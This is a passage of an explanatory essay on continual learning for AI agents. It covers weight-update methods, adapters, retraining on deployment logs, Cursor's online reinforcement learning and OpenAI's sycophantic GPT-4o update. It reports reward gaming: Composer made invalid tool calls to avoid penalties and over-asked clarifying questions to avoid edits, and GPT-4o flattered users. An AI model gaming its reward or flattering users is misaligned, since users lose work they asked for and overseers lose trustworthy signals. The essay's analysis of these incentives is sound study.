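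Repeated updates were less successful. When the model learned a stream of passages one at a time, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined, though it never collapsed. SEAL had no special protection against forgetting. It is also slow to train, because each self-edit is tested by training and evaluating a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. The two rounds of reinforcement learning, with 50 passages and five self-edits for each, would take four to six hours if the tests ran one after another. Every passage also needs questions with known answers, which the accounts department is unlikely to write.

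### Test-time training

Test-time training updates the weights while the model reads. In the version by Tandon and colleagues, the model can look back over only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a training step on predicting each next token in the text it has just read. It can retain information from earlier text only in the updated weights. The updates change only part of the last quarter of the model, and a second component there stays fixed to protect what the model learned in its original training. The developers also choose initial weights that work well after such updates.

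The researchers' 3-billion-parameter model, which had a short attention window and updated its weights as it read, predicted long texts slightly better than a standard model that could look back over the whole text. At 128,000 tokens, it was also 2.7 times faster. But it was very poor at recalling details. When the researchers hid a passkey in a text of that length, the standard model found it 99% of the time and the updating model 6% of the time. A model with the same short window and no updates found it 7% of the time, so the updates did not improve this kind of recall.

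This confirms that compression loses information. The updated weights might capture the general style of a firm's correspondence, but a figure like 40% is the kind of detail they would lose. In these experiments the updates for one text don't carry over to the next, so the method is a substitute for a long context window and doesn't yet give an agent memory between sessions. The original training is also 3.4 times slower on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of it. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) prepares existing models of up to 8 billion parameters with a comparatively short round of additional training, but it also tests them on long documents, not as agents.

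### Nested Learning and the Hope model

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. In a standard model, attention adapts to every new token, the feedforward layers don't change after training, and no component adapts at a speed in between.

The Hope model has a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they learned, while the slow ones change less and retain what they learned for longer. The model can therefore partly recover what a fast block has lost. A smaller component before this chain adjusts how it learns from each new piece of text. Developers can also build the slow and fast blocks from a model they have already trained.

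The researchers tested Hope on learning a new language, answering questions about new documents, and sorting texts into categories as new ones were added. On three sorting tests, a model adapted in this way was more accurate than other continual learning methods and than a model that learned from examples in its prompt. One of these tests uses customers' requests to a bank, but it requires only a single decision for each request, such as recognising that the customer wants to dispute a charge. The agents in the simulated bank mostly failed at the long series of steps that follows such a decision.

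### What the tests leave out

None of the five papers tests a multi-step agent or reports pass^k. The table lists each paper's longest series of updates and its test closest to an agent's work.

| Method | Series of updates | Closest test to agent work |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory finetuning | 1,000 facts; 1,824 pieces of documents | Factual questions |
| Self-distillation | 3 skills | Choosing one correct tool call |
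| SEAL | A stream of passages | Questions about passages; puzzles |
| Test-time training | About 128 steps within one text | Predicting and continuing long texts |
| Hope | Successive groups of text categories | Sorting customers' requests |

Shenfeld and colleagues report results from repeated attempts, but they use pass@k, with up to 128 attempts. This metric counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Self-distillation improved the score, but that doesn't show that the model became more reliable, because the erratic invoice agent also had an excellent pass@k.

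Reliability in an office also sets a stricter limit on forgetting than these tests do. Let q be the share of tasks that a lesson concerns. As before, the agent fails those tasks with probability u without the lesson and v with it. If the update raises the failure rate on all other tasks by d, it is worthwhile only when

q(u − v) > (1 − q)d

Suppose the agent posts 200 invoices a day, or about 4,000 a month, one of which is the cleaning bill. Even if the lesson turns certain failure into certain success, d has to be below 1 in 4,000, or 0.025 percentage points. The smallest loss of older abilities in the self-distillation experiments was 0.1 points. That could be chance, but if it were real and applied to invoices, it would cause about four new errors a month while preventing one. An ordinary test of a thousand invoices would not detect a loss that small.

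The calculation is much more favourable for a skill that the agent uses often. If a lesson concerns a third of all tasks and cuts their failure rate from 30% to 2%, the update is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 14 percentage points to the failure rate on the rest. A firm could also train on a hundred rare lessons in one update, so that the agent suffers the forgetting only once. But unless updates cause almost no forgetting, the many rare situations in the reliability tail are better suited to notes than to weight updates.

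### Separate weights for each customer or job

The cleaning arrangement applies to one firm, so learning about it shouldn't change the model that other firms use. One solution is to give each customer a separate model. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so copies for 1,000 customers would need 14 terabytes. That much disk space is cheap, but running the copies costs more. A provider saves money by processing many customers' requests together with one set of weights in its processors' memory. With separate models, each customer's weights have to be in memory whenever that customer's agent works.

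An adapter avoids most of this. In the most common type, LoRA, the original weights stay frozen and training changes only a small addition to them. If W is a table of d by d weights, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 131,000, or less than 1%. If an adapter for the whole model is 1% of its size, 1,000 customers need 140 gigabytes in addition to the one shared model.

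Adapters also make mistakes easier to undo, because removing one restores the original model exactly. A firm could have one adapter for posting invoices and another for writing letters, so that training on invoices couldn't harm the letters. But the harness would have to choose the right adapter for each task, and some tasks, such as writing to a supplier about a disputed invoice, might need both.

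Adapters don't prevent forgetting while they are in use, as the 71% loss in the trivia experiment shows. Lin and colleagues also note that a small adapter has little room for new knowledge. They consider one customer's data especially hard to learn from because there is little of it and the examples are so similar. A model trained hard on a single message may learn to repeat that message and get worse at everything else.

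The remaining problems are mostly in maintenance. A provider that tests one model before release would have to test a thousand, and retest them after every update, to be sure that none had become less safe or less accurate. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained on. When the provider replaces that model, each customer's adapter has to be retrained, which is possible only if someone has kept the training examples. Written lessons are easier to carry over to a new model, as shown by the two models that read each other's notes in the simulated bank.

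For these reasons, developers find it much easier to update one model centrally for all their customers.

### Whether forgetting is curable

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his collaborator Khurram Javed say that forgetting is curable. They have also argued that the world is far larger than any learner, so no amount of advance training removes the need to keep learning. The tiny model of the two bills gives some support to their claim about forgetting. It forgot the old bill because of how the training step distributed the change between its weights, and with a different step it learned the new bill without forgetting the old one. In the experiments with larger models, sparse updates and self-distillation removed most, though not all, of the forgetting that ordinary training causes.

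Sceptics can reply that each fix works under conditions that a workplace may not meet. Wang and colleagues found that a method that did well early on could collapse in continual training. The sparse method has handled a thousand updates, but only with facts that a search could have found. Bing Liu's description of human-level learning also includes much more than remembering.

Even if forgetting were solved, the agent would still have the problem of outdated lessons. When the sister company's share rises from 40% to 45%, the agent needs to lose the old figure while keeping everything else. Someone can correct a note by changing one number, but to correct the weights, the provider has to train the model again and check that it no longer uses 40% when an invoice is worded differently.

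Sholto Douglas forecast a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, but published work on weight updates had not provided one by early October. The experiments with a reported model size used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and none of them measured whether an agent became more dependable as it did a job. Laboratories may have better unpublished methods, and almost three months of the year remain. Douglas also didn't specify where the learning has to happen. If well-managed notes count, the forecast is closer to coming true, because Claude Fable 5 did well on Continual Learning Bench with its own written memory.

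## Retraining the model on failures from deployment

A developer that finds a common failure in its agents' logs can correct it for every customer at once by training a new version of the model. Customers don't have to keep notes or maintain adapters, but the correction has to suit all of them.

Suppose thousands of firms use the same accounting agent, and it often posts a shared bill without checking how the firm split the last one. The developer could correct this in six steps:

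1. Collect logs. The harness records each request, tool call and result, and what the user did afterwards.
2. Select failures. The developer searches for signs of trouble, such as entries that someone later reversed, and groups similar cases.
3. Turn them into training signal. A reversal can count against the original entry, and the corrected entry can serve as an example of the right answer.
4. Train the model on these cases.
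5. Test the new version for regressions, meaning tasks that the old version did better, including tasks that have nothing to do with shared bills.
6. Release it, often to a small share of users first.

Few companies publish how long this takes. Cursor, which makes a code editor, takes about five hours to run the whole loop for its coding agent. OpenAI released five major updates to its chatbot model GPT-4o in about a year. Neither company gives a time for every step.

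Logs are hard to turn into training signal, partly because a user's silence is as ambiguous to the developer as it is to a single agent. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that clicks, copies and skips provide no definite examples of bad answers. Some answers are also more likely than others to draw a reaction, so silence can mean different things for different answers.

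Explicit ratings have problems too. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *Continual Learning*, Arjun Karanam calls thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings incredibly noisy. He co-founded Trajectory, which sells tools for this kind of training. He says programmers tend to accept whatever a coding agent does and discover several commits later that it broke something. He would rather record edits, undos and retries. Many companies also discard the tool calls and the work of subagents, which makes it hard to learn from the whole task. Even a complete log may not show what the agent changed if a tool returns only "Done".

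### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. It makes one prediction at a time and so isn't an agent, but *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes its training loop in unusual detail. Cursor uses online reinforcement learning. It releases a version of the model, records which suggestions users accept, adjusts the weights accordingly and releases the result.

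Training needs a number, called the reward, for each thing the model does. Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion could earn 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is above zero exactly when p is above 25%. A model trained to maximise this reward learns to show nothing when it is too unsure. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's length and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

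To raise the average reward J, the training procedure estimates its gradient:

∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the code, a is what the model does, π(a | s) is the probability that the model does it, R is the reward, and E is the average over many requests. Each training step makes rewarded behaviour more likely and penalised behaviour less likely. The formula holds only if the data come from the model being trained. Each step changes the weights, so Cursor has to release the new version and watch what users do with it before taking the next step. That took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025, enough time for roughly 25 to 33 million requests at the average daily rate.

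The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from withholding suggestions users didn't want. That is valuable in an editor, where the programmer keeps typing, but an accounting agent that declines an invoice leaves the work for somebody else.

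### Composer and the gaps in its reward

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. Coding models usually practise in simulated environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate the person.

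Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and runs automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant regression, it releases the new version. A cycle takes five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Kokotajlo had imagined developers retraining weekly and eventually daily, and Cursor's cycle is already faster than that for one product.

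The published gains are small. In an A/B test with live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor didn't publish the starting rates, the margins of error or the number of retraining cycles. If the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups is relative, a starting rate of 10% of requests would have fallen to about 9.7%, and halving the rate would take about 22 improvements of that size.

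Training also twice rewarded behaviour that didn't help anyone. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as requesting a file in the wrong format. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded session couldn't lower its reward. An invalid call was in effect worth zero, the same as silence in the Tab example, but Cursor had intended Tab to stay silent when unsure and had created Composer's incentive by accident. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

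The other case is harder to judge from a log. Part of Composer's reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised asking too often. The share of responses with an edit would have fallen steeply if the company hadn't noticed and changed the formula. In an accounts department, an agent with this habit would make very few errors, but its manager would have to post most of the invoices herself.

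Jackson and colleagues accept that live training creates more opportunities for such tricks, since a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data or computes rewards. They argue that the tricks are also more likely to be caught, because real users want their work done and notice when it isn't. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but users are no safeguard against bad behaviour they like.

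### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI had that problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and released the update.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

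An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 1 on ratings. If ratings have weight w in the total reward and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total is 1 − 0.5w for the candid answer and 0.6 + 0.4w for the flattering one. The flattering answer scores higher once w is above about 44%. Several changes that each take a little weight from the main signal can together push w past that point, even if none would alone.

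OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It released the update on 24 and 25 April and recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

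The ratings were only one of several changes, so the case doesn't prove that they caused the fault. It shows that a company with a lot of user feedback can misread it, partly because the users in the trial were answering a different question from the one that mattered. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Feedback on an agent's work has the same weakness. A manager who had forgotten about the sister company might well give a thumbs up to a cleaning bill posted in full to one firm. The end-of-week thumbs up in Patel's 2027 scenario would be no more reliable unless someone had checked the week's work.

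### Failures that many users share

Pooled retraining works best on failures that are common across customers and have the same fix for all of them. Karanam's example is a tool that agents repeatedly call incorrectly. He would train the correct usage into the weights because every customer benefits from it. He would keep one user's dislike of subagents in that user's context, and have the harness supply a fact such as a company's delisting.

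Training a shared model on the sister company's 40% share would do harm even if the developer had permission, because the figure is wrong for nearly all other firms. The model can instead learn to look up last month's entry, ask the manager and save the answer, which makes an agent more likely to find the share and keep a record of it. Retraining and written memory therefore complement each other, and a better model may need fewer corrections before its notes are useful.

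Rare failures are harder to correct through retraining. Pooling experience from many copies of the model captures more of them, but someone still has to recognise each one and make sure it influences training enough. Jackson and colleagues say that even with data from the current model, their reward signal is noisy and they need large batches to make progress. A mistake in one bankruptcy case would barely affect training on such a batch, so the developer would have to pick it out and build practice tasks around it.

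Logs may also contain too few of the failures that matter most, because users stop asking for tasks an agent does badly. Karanam describes people who try a task at the edge of what a product can do, see it fail and go back to easier requests. If the accounts department stopped using the agent for three-year reconciliations after one failure, the developer would see one failed task and then hundreds of successful invoices.

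Developers of self-driving cars have long used a similar loop. Engineers study recordings of moments when a car behaved badly, add similar scenes to its training and simulations, and send improved software to the whole fleet. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and its successor Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. Hardware, maps and regulation account for some of those eleven years, but the timeline still suggests that retraining can take years to cover the many rare situations a car meets. A taxi company also has advantages that the maker of an office agent lacks, because its cars share public roads with common rules and it owns the recordings.

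### What the data terms allow

A developer may train on an agent's failures only if the customer's terms permit it, and current terms treat individuals and businesses very differently. OpenAI may train on what individuals do in ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, adopted the same rule for individual users of its coding assistant Copilot from 24 April 2026, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Anthropic asks individuals to choose, and keeps new chats and coding sessions for five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they don't, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Cursor may train on code, prompts and editing actions when a user has turned off Privacy Mode, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

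AI companies usually don't train models on business customers' data by default. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid the company to train on these customers' content, although its *Service Specific Terms* let a customer opt in through a partner programme. OpenAI also doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in. GitHub doesn't train on data from its Business and Enterprise plans. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, Privacy Mode, which prevents training on customer data, is on by default for teams.

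The accounts department is a business customer, so its agent's mistakes would not normally enter the training data. Most of the data developers can use comes from individuals, and at Cursor and GitHub from people writing code. This may be partly why the best-documented loops are for coding, though programmers' edits are also easy to record. Excluding business data also leaves agents for confidential office work, where local mistakes are common, with the least to learn from.

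An exception in OpenAI's terms also affects the quality of the data. If a user who has opted out of training rates an answer, OpenAI may use the whole conversation. OpenAI can therefore use rated conversations from more people than unrated ones, even though ratings were among the suspected causes of the sycophantic update.

### Whether laboratories are wasting the data

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that laboratories are throwing away their most valuable data. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet deployment is the only place where a developer can see how organisations really work, what they want from an agent and which mistakes it makes there. He compares the models to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more classroom case studies but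 is never allowed to take an internship.

The claim is too strong for individual users. OpenAI says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, and the other companies' terms allow them to do something similar. None of these documents shows how much data the companies use or how much it helps, so a good deal may still be wasted.

Patel's description fits business data better, but the main reason labs don't train on that data is that customers haven't agreed to it. They have good reasons to refuse. A model trained on a firm's records might reproduce some of them for outsiders, and even if it never did, the firm's methods would help improve a tool its competitors also use. A lab that ignored these concerns could lose those customers.

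There are also technical reasons. Malicious users are a risk, and a model can exploit any flaw in the reward, as Composer did. Patel accepts that knowledge specific to one deployment can't be put into a shared training run. The self-distillation methods he favours need no separate reward, but they would still require the customer's permission.

Developers have some ways around the contracts. GitHub trained on data from Microsoft employees before turning to its users' data, and reports higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, without giving figures. Employees of a software company are good stand-ins for other programmers but probably not for accountants. Karanam suggests generating artificial tasks that resemble a customer's data and checking the resemblance statistically, without training on the originals. He gives no results, and whether a contract allows this would depend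 on its wording. An agent could learn from artificial invoices that firms often share bills, but the invoices shouldn't reveal who pays 40% of a particular bill.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which might learn a firm's coding habits from that firm's sessions. Such versions would bring back the costs of separate weights, and a small firm might not produce enough data. In September 2025, Tab received more requests per second than the 4,000 invoices the accounts department receives in a month.

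### Testing every new version

Retraining can damage abilities that nobody meant to change, so a developer can't assume that a new version is as reliable as the old one and has to test the new one. The developer also has to repeat the safety tests, because an update that makes an agent finish more tasks could also make it more willing to act without permission.

The number of test runs grows quickly as agents improve. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an update has made failures half as common again. With the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the change and a 5% risk of a false alarm), each version needs roughly this many independent runs:

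| Failure rate, old version | Failure rate, new version | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 39,000 |

Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce these numbers, but detecting the same proportional decline in an agent that is ten times more reliable still takes about ten times as much testing. The calculation also covers only one kind of task, so a developer that wants to detect declines on invoices, letters and tax filings separately needs enough runs of each.

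More computers can run tests side by side, but they can't make a single long task finish sooner. A full test of a twelve-hour task takes at least twelve hours, so it doesn't fit into a five-hour cycle. User feedback also slows down as tasks get longer. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result.

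The delay is far longer for monthly work. If Cursor released a new version every five hours, it would release about 144 versions between a wrongly posted bill and its correction one month later. The correction would apply to the behaviour of a model replaced long before. The developer could still use it as an example of the right answer, but the formula behind online reinforcement learning would need adjustment. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such old data also makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

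Some checks need people, so besides running automated evaluations, OpenAI has experienced staff spend time with each new model. Their unease was the only warning the company had about the April update. Afterwards it said that it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when users in a trial like the model, and that it would sometimes add a test phase with volunteers. It also concluded that no launch is small. These measures make a release safer, but they can't all be completed in a few hours.

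A developer could instead release quickly, watch closely and withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did within days. That is reasonable for software that suggests code to a programmer who can reject it, but restoring the old model doesn't recover money that an agent has already paid out on its own. The firm using the agent would also have to find every payment the faulty version made. It might reasonably prefer an agent that changes twice a year, after its own staff have tested the new version on last year's invoices.
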